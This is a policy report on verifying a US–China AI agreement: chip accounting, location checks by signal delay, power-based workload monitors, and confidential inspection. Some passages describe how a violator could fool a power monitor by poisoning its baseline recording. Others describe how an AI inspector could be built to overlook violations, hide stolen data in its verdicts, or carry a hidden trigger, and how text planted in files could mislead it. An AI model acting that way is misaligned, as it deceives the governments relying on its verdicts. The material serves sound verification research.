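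The risk of cheating depends on the agreement. Secretly selling chips to a terrorist group would endanger China's own people for a small profit, so China has a good reason to comply with a ban on such sales. It would gain far more from hiding a large training run, and a promise to declare such runs is worth little without reliable checks.

China has similar reasons to doubt the United States. When reporters asked Trump about cyberattacks after the Beijing summit, he answered, "what they do, we do too." His remark may make it easier to leave espionage out of an agreement, since neither side can claim to be innocent. It also confirms that American agencies could abuse an inspector's access to a Chinese data centre.

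### Obstacles in the United States

Trump's position has changed from month to month. Before the September summit he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and a day or so later he announced guardrails with Xi. These statements are compatible if he accepts a deal between two leaders but rejects an international agency. That position would rule out the kind of agency that Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement needs.

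Trump's cabinet is divided over chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling them to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a harder line. Bessent also leads the administration's relations with China and set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His department directed the November chip rule. He is therefore involved in both subjects that a deal trading chips for inspections would have to combine, though he has not proposed one. He told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

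The division gives Beijing a reason to deal with Trump personally and put off lasting commitments. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Xi's officials needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. A promise obtained this way could disappear when an official loses influence or Trump leaves office.

Congress could block an agreement or reduce its value. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The president can make an executive agreement without that vote, but his successor could abandon it, and he could not use it to allow chip sales that a statute forbids. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. Other members want to restrict AI itself. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November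 for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Both groups could oppose a deal that gave China more chips in return for inspections, because it would relax the controls and let AI development continue.

Industry is also divided. In May, CSIS listed NVIDIA's Jensen Huang among the opponents of chip controls, who argue that restrictions cost American companies a huge market and speed up China's efforts to supply itself. NVIDIA might welcome a shared regime that reopened the Chinese market, even with the burden of tracking chips. CSIS also reports that three major American model developers have complained of distillation attacks, a form of copying that a workable security agreement would not cover. These developers would have to share more about their projects without gaining protection from such attacks.

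Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", is now chief AI officer at Meta, which would have to comply with any such agreement. In an essay on 22 November, he wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that researchers would need to depart from the "default path". The essay suggests some support for restraint inside a leading company, but it does not show that Meta would agree to admit Chinese inspectors.

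### Starting with two powers

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the risk of requiring too many parties at the start. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and some still have not, thirty years after it opened for signature. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. It took effect in 1970, although France and China did not join until 1992.

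The United States and China could begin with measures that require no one else's agreement. They could define the incidents each must report, notify each other of thefts, visit each other's largest sites and ban fortified data centres. These measures also bear most directly on AI deterrence, because the projects most likely to provoke sabotage are in those two countries.

The two powers could also start a release threshold alone while nearly all the developers able to cross it are American or Chinese. If the best developer elsewhere were 18 months behind, they would have at most 18 months to win over its government. A chip register is less suited to starting with only two countries. Without Taiwanese production records, undeclared chips could go straight from the factory to a secret site, so Taiwan's factories would have to take part almost from the beginning. The Dutch and Japanese governments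 could join later, since a new chip factory takes years to build. Host states would need to join before the two powers relied on the register to find large training runs abroad.

Washington could instead begin with its allies, as Belfield expects. They could agree on stricter rules sooner, but Beijing would probably see the agreement as another CoCom, and it would not make Chinese projects any more visible. If Washington started with Beijing, allies that have given up sales to China at American request might resent a bargain made without them. Consulting them during the negotiations could make this less likely.

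More states could join an AI agreement later despite American opposition to new oversight bodies. States joined the NPT by depositing documents with the American, British or Soviet government. An AI agreement could use the same method, and teams from existing agencies could carry out the inspections.

### What excluded states could do

A state could benefit from the agreement without joining it. If the United States and China kept terrorists from obtaining chips, every country would be safer, including those that had accepted no inspections. Governments with nothing the two powers needed would have little reason to join unless membership gave them chips or access to models.

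Other states could bargain over their cooperation. Malaysia and the Gulf states could all demand the same terms for admitting inspectors, so that the two powers could not play them off against each other. The Netherlands could delay new equipment controls until it had a say in the rules. These states would have the most influence before the agreement began to depend on them, and the two powers would benefit from settling terms early.

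A determined state might prefer to stay out of the agreements and build its own AI capacity. India refused to sign the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, and still won an exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules. A state outside the AI agreements might expect the same outcome. It could hire researchers from leading laboratories, adapt open-weight models and offer data centres to companies that wanted to avoid inspection. The United States and China could respond by withholding chips and cloud services, but this would work only if both kept doing so.

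## Verifying where the chips are

If the United States and China exchanged chip counts, each would want to check the other's figures. The usual proposal is chip accounting, in which inspectors compare what a state declares with what they find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) shows how inspectors could borrow most of their methods from nuclear arms control, especially from the IAEA.

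### Keeping an account of chips

Each state first declares the number, types, sites and serial numbers of its advanced chips as a baseline. Baker points out that even a dishonest declaration is useful if it is detailed. A rival would have to find most of the state's data centres to disprove a national total, but could expose a false list of sites by visiting just one.

Counting new chips starts at the factory. Inspectors could fit counters to the chipmaking machines, compare output with purchases of materials, and watch the gates. The United States and the Soviet Union had foreign monitors at the gates of three missile plants, who lived nearby and checked any departing object large enough to hold a banned missile. An AI chip is small enough for a worker to carry out in a bag, so counting chips inside the factory would matter more than watching the gates.

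Sales records follow each chip from owner to owner, as a licensing system would require. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that a few large distributors supply a worldwide network of small resellers, which makes later sales much harder to trace. Sellers can also forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness.

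Inspectors check the register against the physical chips by picking serial numbers at random and requiring the operator to produce the matching chips. But a matching label doesn't prove that a chip is genuine. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using a cryptographic key, a secret number unique to that chip.

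Cameras and seals can monitor chips between inspections. The IAEA puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and seals containers of nuclear material. If the seals are intact and the video shows that nobody entered, the last count is still valid. This would work well for chips in a warehouse, but people have to enter a working data centre for tasks such as replacing chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year and have to account for each one.

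A chip is removed from the inventory once inspectors have watched its destruction. Baker suggests that owners could store chips until they are obsolete instead of destroying them, though even old chips can run trained models.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

A chip agreement would have to specify how large a loss inspectors must detect and how quickly. For plutonium, the IAEA looks for a loss of 8 kilograms, its estimate of what one bomb requires. It visits nuclear sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon a state could turn the material into a weapon. By the earlier estimate, 32,000 advanced chips could finish a leading training run in about 90 days, so inspectors would have to notice a loss of that size within weeks. They would have about nine months to notice a loss of 10,000 chips.

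Baker found that nuclear accounting has worked well at declared sites. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under those safeguards, and the agency failed to notice. After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had come close to a bomb, the agency negotiated Additional Protocols, which let inspectors investigate suspicious sites almost anywhere in a country. Baker knows of no major failure under the protocols, but few states have tested them.

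The IAEA's safeguards took about three decades to develop. They at first covered only research reactors, expanded during the 1960s to all declared nuclear facilities, and were extended to secret ones in the 1990s. Changes that needed national ratification took years longer than those the agency could make under its existing powers. Baker does not estimate how long an AI system would need, but he recommends starting with a limited one whose rules allow inspectors to expand it. He also says researchers must first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments that waited until superintelligence seemed near would have little time to develop these methods or expand the system.

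The Soviet Union refused inspections in the 1972 missile agreements because it feared spying, yet in later treaties the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and admitted inspectors. The hosts escorted the inspectors and checked their equipment. Under the New START treaty of 2010, they put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. This history weakens the objection that no military would give a rival a list of its data centres. But the superpowers also had missiles on submarines that would survive an attack on the listed bases, and a state may have no such reserve of AI chips.

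The superpowers did not trust each other when they began allowing missile inspections, first of intermediate-range missiles and later of long-range ones. Reciprocity helped in the wider nuclear regime, where the nuclear powers eased other states' fears of a commercial disadvantage by accepting safeguards on their own civilian plants. One provision of the START I treaty would be a poor model for AI because it let either side suspend nearly all inspections while dispersing its forces in a crisis. A state planning a sudden dash for superintelligence could use a similar clause to shut inspectors out.

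Chip inspectors would also lack a kind of physical evidence that the IAEA relies on. The agency's inspectors found particles of man-made uranium in samples from three undeclared sites in Iran. A room that once held 10,000 chips would contain no such trace after the owner removed them.

### How many chips inspectors must check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips but 1,000 are missing. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 99 per cent chance of being where it should be. The probability that n checks find at least one gap is

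1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 checks, the chance of finding a gap is about 95 per cent. It falls to about 63 per cent if only 330 chips are missing, which is roughly the number of advanced chips at which the American remote-access rule begins to apply. Inspectors would then need about 900 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing. If 1,000 were missing from a million, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks. This would still disrupt little computing. For a rough estimate, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. On that assumption, 900 checks would take up 0.25 per cent of a year's computing on 100,000 chips, and four such inspections a year would take up 1 per cent.

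These calculations assume that every chip on the register is equally likely to be selected, that the operator cannot predict which chips will be selected, and that inspectors always recognise a missing or false chip. If inspectors recognised only 80 per cent of them, they would need about 375 checks instead of 300. Visiting too few sites can reduce the chance of detection even more. If the chips were spread over 20 sites and all the missing ones belonged to a single site, inspectors who visited five sites would have at most a 25 per cent chance of discovering that any were missing, however many chips they examined.

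Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to sample many sites without visiting them. Owners would send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. This could work in countries that buy American chips. China would be unlikely to accept it on its own territory unless the United States had to send chips to a Chinese office in return.

A single missing chip is weak evidence of a violation, because records can lag behind repairs. If a data centre's records ran a month behind, about 38 of 100,000 chips would be away from their listed places, and a random check of 300 chips would find at least one missing about 11 per cent of the time. An agreement should therefore specify how many unexplained absences justify a larger count. Sampling also cannot find undeclared chips.

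### Locating chips by signal delay

A chip that is switched on and connected to a network can provide evidence of its location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip authenticates its reply with its cryptographic key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

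The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away the chip can be. Cables take indirect routes and equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than that limit, and a slow reply does not prove that it is far away. The method can confirm that a chip is near a particular server, so its value depends on where the servers are. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond, placing the chip within 100 kilometres, to rule out China.

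Several servers can narrow the area further, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the right country in most cases.

The 1,000-kilometre limit assumes that the signal travels through fibre, that the server's clock and location are reliable, and that nobody else has the chip's key. Using the speed of light in a vacuum gives a more cautious limit of 1,500 kilometres. A capable state might undermine the other assumptions, so Avellar and Grunewald treat signal delay as an early warning that can be followed up with video checks or visits. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method's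 feasibility as high but gives a timescale of two to four years.

Signal delay cannot be used to locate chips that are in transit, in a warehouse or on an isolated network. RAND's highest security level requires such a network for storing model weights, so a power that protected its weights this well would have to accept more on-site visits. The two powers would also have to agree on who ran the servers that measure the delay, since Beijing would have little reason to trust servers run by NVIDIA.

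### Location features and American law in late 2026

Engineers have demonstrated a basic version of the method on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Around the beginning of December 2026, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds", customers that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The requirement does not cover every foreign buyer. According to Eastland, the software can track the chips' location for American government audits.

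In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The December announcement supports his account for basic tracking but does not show that the software could withstand a hostile government.

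The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the bill did not oblige companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off features, and that it let the Commerce Department waive some rules. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require some kind of security mechanism on exported chips.

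Laiba Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic site audits could satisfy that requirement. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The version in the annual defence bill, which had not become law as of early December, still allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

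Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people who report smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the fines the government collects. It had passed the Senate but still needed a House vote when *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* appeared. Informants could find chips that are no longer in official records and that neither audits nor location software would reveal.

All these measures serve American export controls, and their results go to the US government. A joint agreement could use the same technology only if China also received the results. China might still refuse, since the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's agreement treats hidden monitoring functions in exported equipment as a threat.

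### Finding undeclared data centres

Nuclear experience suggests that inspectors rarely find secret sites alone. According to Baker, the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and in three of them it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. The IAEA's visits then gave the accusations international credibility. The United States and China would probably also have to rely mainly on intelligence agencies to find each other's undeclared data centres.

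*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests checking sensitive sites with satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply-chain records, but does not say how small a site each could reveal. The chips' power draw gives a rough indication. The table uses the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, and an average of 1.2 kilowatts for an American home.

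| Chips | Power | Equivalent in homes | What might reveal the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | About 20 | Purchase records or an informant |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | About 1,200 | The electricity supplier's records |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | About 12,000 | Those records, a large power connection and rows of cooling units |
| 32,000 | 45 megawatts | About 37,000 | Major construction, power lines and waste heat visible to satellites |

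The smallest group matches the limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites, a rule that could not be enforced by satellite.

Satellites are most useful for large new sites, where analysts can follow the construction for months. They are less useful when a project moves into an existing industrial building with its own power supply. Even a clear picture may not show what a building is for. Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

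Electricity records can reveal smaller sites, because a supplier would notice a new customer drawing a megawatt. These records belong to the supplier or the host government. They would help a government find a company breaking its rules, but a government hiding its own project could withhold them. A foreign rival would then have to estimate power use from visible power lines, transformers and cooling equipment.

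Supply-chain records can track chips in buildings of any size, but their usefulness depends on their accuracy. If the records failed to account for 1 per cent of the 3.4 million chips that NVIDIA and AMD applied to sell to China, the missing 34,000 would be enough for a leading training run. The records might show that a shipment had disappeared, but investigators would still have to find it.

Together, these methods would give a rival a good chance of noticing a new site with 32,000 chips before it finished a leading training run, but they would probably miss a site with a few hundred. This may be enough for deterrence as long as a destabilising project needs tens of thousands of chips.

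### Older chips and Chinese-made chips

Chips sold before accounting began are hard to count because inspectors have no reliable starting total. When the IAEA first inspected North Korea, its measurements showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but no measurement of a data centre can show how many chips its owner bought in earlier years. Inspectors could compare a state's declaration with manufacturers' past sales, but resale, smuggling and unrecorded scrapping would make any difference hard to interpret.

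Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already in circulation. He warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that states expecting an agreement might build up secret stocks before it takes effect. Some chips are in military data centres that governments may refuse to open. Manufacturers could add location features to some older chips through software updates, but owners who want to hide their chips would have no reason to install the updates.

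The old chips will not wear out soon either. If the replacement rate at the American supercomputing centre stayed constant, about 96 per cent of them would still work after ten years, though they would be slower than newer chips.

Chips made in China pose a different problem, because Washington has no sales records for them and no trusted key inside each chip. Baker's factory controls would require foreign inspectors, and perhaps their instruments, inside Chinese chip plants. American export controls are meant to hold those plants back, so Beijing would fear that production figures would help Washington tighten them. Beijing could demand equal access to the factories that make NVIDIA's chips, but many of these are in Taiwan, whose status the two governments dispute.

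Without access, Washington would have to estimate Chinese output from imports of machines, materials and memory. Foreign technicians who service the machines may also learn how heavily a factory uses them. The Match Act could reduce that information, although Eastland reports that lawmakers have replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement for American permission.

The gap left by older chips will shrink as new production reduces their share of the world's compute, but the gap left by China's own chips will grow if its industry succeeds. The powers could start by counting Chinese chips at declared data centres and leave factory inspections until later, as the superpowers did with their long-range missiles. Until those inspections began, chips sent directly from a Chinese factory to a secret site would go uncounted.

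### How tracking could become infeasible

*The Closing Window* argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett points out that a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Both facts help inspectors, but neither is permanent. Even if the largest sites kept most of the chips, enough could accumulate elsewhere for a large secret training run. Barnett thinks such a spread might be effectively irreversible.

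Better algorithms would make the untracked chips more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 32,000 chips today would, in two years, need about 3,600 chips at the lowest rate, drawing only about 5 megawatts, and nine chips at the highest. The range is too wide to predict when tracking would fail, but even the lowest rate would soon put dangerous projects below the size that satellites can easily spot. Developers are also learning to spread training over several sites, which could remove the need for one large building.

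Barnett sees no clear sign by which governments would know they had waited too long, so he wants them to act early. He recommends that they identify existing stocks of chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. He would also require new chips to prove their location in order to function. It would be hard to persuade China to accept this last measure, because its data centres would depend on a system that a rival might control.

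Barnett's standard is stricter than deterrence requires. He wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, and a single hidden project could defeat a halt. Deterrence can work despite some hidden chips if a racing state still expects to fail. But if a project someday needed only a few thousand chips, many more states and companies could attempt one, and rivals would have to stop them all.

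Barnett also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are. Satellites can probably find most of these sites already, so the exchange would reveal little secret information. It would give each side an initial list of sites to check while the largest projects are still easy to see.

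## Verifying what the chips do and whether weights stay secret

Even with a complete list of data centres and an accurate count of the chips in each, a rival would not know how the chips were being used. A cluster of 32,000 advanced chips can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next, with no change to the chips, the building or the power lines.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, divides the problem into four checks. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators describe their work truthfully, that this work obeys the rules, that their known data centres do no other large-scale work, and that they have no hidden data centres. Chip accounting covers only the last of these. A well-informed violator will look for the weakest check, so if three checks each catch 90 per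 cent of violations and the other catches 40 per cent, inspectors will catch that violator only about 40 per cent of the time.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence, which they call layers. If states built all six, a violator would have to evade several at once. The proposals apply to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they take into account that a government may be determined to hide a violation.

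| Layer | Evidence | What states would have to build | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that a chip ran | Chips that both powers trust, perhaps replacing millions in use | Some features exist, but skilled attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | Tapping devices that both sides have vetted, and small clusters to analyse the samples | Mostly designs, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
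| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and clusters to re-run declared work | Early tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Private contact with inspectors, rewards and protection | Usable soon, but of uncertain reliability |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Access to staff and an agreed range of questions | Usable soon, but of uncertain reliability |
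| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Little beyond existing agencies | In use, but hard for third parties to check |

Records kept inside a chip would be the most direct evidence of what it does, because the other layers infer this from outside. These records would rely on two existing features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could log everything the chip does. Confidential computing lets two parties feed encrypted data to a program they have both approved, without either seeing the other's data.

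Neither feature has a strong security record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work running on several chips at once, though NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would.

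Network taps avoid the need to trust the AI chip. A tap between individual chips would reveal the most, but engineers would have to redesign the hardware that connects them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) instead propose tapping the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Their device would compute a hash of the passing data, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal their contents. The rival power would receive only the hashes, but it could later pick some at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a confidential check. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 of these checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of detecting it.

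This device is still a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make the results of secret work hard to smuggle out of the building, but it would not stop the work. That is a serious gap if the danger is an intelligence recursion, because AI systems could design their successors inside the data centre and send nothing out until they had finished.

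Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 per cent. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the real figure might be lower. Baker and colleagues expect the number of people involved to shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

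### What power use reveals

Analogue sensors made the most visible progress in 2026. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. The software could tell from five-second recordings whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing other work, with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. An operator would find it harder to fake the current in a chip's supply cable than the readings the chip reports about itself, which can be faked.

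The researchers then tried to disguise training as the ordinary running of a model. An improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of four disguises. The fourth used a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, which trains an existing model further with little computation by adjusting a small set of added numbers. The detector caught between 48 and 88 per cent of that training, but a separate test that looked for each update to the model raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

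Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, described a monitoring method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record the chip's supply current during that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm when the current looks different from the recording. In a test on one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

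The monitor's reliability depends on what the original recording contains. Kimpson found that 18 five-second samples of training, mixed into the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, were enough to hide one of the disguised training runs completely. An operator could therefore hide such a run by training for 90 seconds during the recording. The monitor would still raise no alarm during permitted work, so nothing would seem wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later run some forbidden work themselves to test the alarm. Even that may not be enough, because the compromised monitor still caught undisguised training and so could pass the test.

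Both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter could also detect training hidden in the declared work of a whole data centre, provided the chips trained in step. But the study used simulated power readings, so the result still needs confirmation in a real data centre.

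Distinguishing training from other work would not be enough to show whether a project was destabilising. Automated AI research would also involve a great deal of ordinary model use, with thousands of copies writing code and planning experiments. Its power use might look much like that of a busy commercial service. Inspectors would need to know which models were running and what they were working on, which requires access to the records that developers most want to protect.

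### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that one of 100 large data centres hosts a destabilising project. A test catches 90 per cent of such projects but wrongly flags 5 per cent of other data centres. On average it will flag 0.9 guilty sites and 4.95 innocent ones, so the chance that any given flag is correct is

0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 15 per cent

A rival that attacked every flagged site would hit about six data centres, five of them harmless. The test still helps inspectors decide where to look next, because it narrows the search from 100 sites to about six, and a site that passes has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of hosting the project.

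A second test of the same quality, applied only to the flagged sites, would raise the chance that a flag is correct to about 77 per cent, but the two tests together would catch only 81 per cent of destabilising projects. Inspectors could instead investigate any site that failed either test, which would catch 99 per cent of projects but make only about 9 per cent of flags correct. Adding layers of verification therefore helps most if one suspicious result is enough to start an inquiry but a finding of guilt requires several.

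These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. A harmless new program that changed both a chip's power use and its network traffic could set off two alarms at once. A visit or an interview would be a better second test than another sensor, because it would be less likely to be wrong for the same reason as the first test.

Frequent testing makes the problem worse. If inspectors repeated the original test every month and the mistakes were independent, a harmless data centre would have a 46 per cent chance of being falsely flagged at least once a year. In the earlier deterrence model, a state gains 9 from a successful project and loses 9 from a stopped one. A 46 per cent risk of mistaken attack raises the chance of failure needed for deterrence from 50 to 73 per cent.

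Sensors on individual chips would produce far more alarms. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good result for a single chip, but at that rate 32,000 separate monitors would raise about 3,600 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns across many chips.

The 5 per cent error rate in the example could also be much too low for some kinds of work. When Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's improved detector on new recordings, it classified every sample of a chip reading users' prompts as training. An earlier version of the detector made this mistake 2.4 per cent of the time, but it missed one of the hidden training runs entirely.

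### Inspecting without learning secrets

An inspector who can read a project's code can also steal it, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much information leaves an inspection. A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" reveals almost nothing. A copy of the weights would take terabytes, but a few kilobytes could contain a valuable training method. The limit has to apply to the whole series of inspections, because a rival that could choose its questions freely would collect a kilobyte of information from about 8,000 yes-or-no answers.

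The analysis could take place in a small "trusted cluster". The rival would supply and operate the computers, so it would know that nobody had rigged them. The developer would control the room, block radio signals and search people on their way out. The developer would also bring in the records that inspectors had selected, and the computers would repeat short stretches of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the test would have to allow small differences, and a violator could try to exploit that tolerance. Keeping the records would add perhaps 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model.

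Divided control avoids the need to build a chip that both powers trust, which is one of the hardest problems. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single method can give enough assurance that a capable opponent has not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. The tapping device that Cankaya and colleagues propose also works without a jointly trusted processor. It would split the light in the optical fibre that carries hashes to the rival, so the developer could check that nothing else was leaving. The two sides would jointly generate random numbers to overwrite the parts of each message's address information where the developer might hide a signal.

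Human inspectors can follow up a strange result in ways that a fixed program cannot, but nobody can make them forget what they have seen. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest might avoid both limitations. According to Baker and colleagues, an AI system could design new tests during an inspection, and the two sides could then wipe its memory. Baker and colleagues are unsure when AI systems will be capable and reliable enough for this.

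### Who would vouch for the AI inspector?

Each power would suspect an AI inspector built by the other, because the builder could train it to overlook certain violations, report violations that had not happened, or hide stolen information in its verdicts. A developer under inspection could also plant text in its files to mislead the inspector.

Arms control has solved a simpler version of this problem. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that trained experts can independently confirm such physical measurements, but see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret how models work internally, but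 their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

Both sides could test an AI inspector on sample projects with known violations. This would measure ordinary mistakes but might not reveal a hidden instruction that took effect only in a real inspection. Each power could also supply its own AI inspector, and both inspectors would examine the same files in the same sealed cluster. Agreement between them would be persuasive because neither power would want to help the other cheat. If the inspectors disagreed, people would have to decide which to believe, and they might need to see the files that the arrangement was supposed to protect.

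Only some of the methods for confidential inspection have been tested. Researchers have identified the type of work a single chip is doing from its power use. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, the UK AI Security Institute evaluated a model using confidential computing. The partners wanted the pilot to succeed, so it did not show whether the method would work against a government trying to cheat. The tapping device and the shared cluster are plausible but have not been demonstrated, and an AI inspector that both Washington and Beijing would trust is conjecture.

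### Checking that weights stay secret

Commitments to protect model weights need to be verified separately, because an operator can run only permitted work and still let somebody steal the weights. A ban on publishing dangerous weights is the easiest commitment to check. Anyone can download a published model and test it, although an anonymous upload may leave doubt about whether the developer or a thief released it. A secret copy is much harder to find because it fits on a few storage drives and uses no electricity while stored.

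Baker and colleagues exclude the general security of AI companies from their framework, but some of its methods could help there too. Staff could report whether a company followed security rules that affected their daily work. Chips with reliable security features could keep weights encrypted so that only other approved chips could read them. Taps on every outgoing cable would make it harder for a thief to send out a large file unnoticed, but they would not detect an employee who walked out with a storage drive.

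Governments could also adapt ideas from a 2023 workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists incident sharing and joint red-teaming among the steps that might reduce mistrust between states. In red-teaming, friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The table applies these two ideas and ordinary audits to the protection of weights.

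| Method | What it could establish | What it could miss | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Whether the agreed protections are in place | Copies kept elsewhere, unknown software flaws and disloyal staff | The layout of the system and its weak points |
| Shared incident reports | That a theft took place and what the stolen model can do | Thefts that the victim never noticed or chose to hide | Which intrusions the victim can detect |
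| Red-team test | Whether a team with a given budget can reach the weights | Attackers with more money, time or inside help | Working methods of attack |

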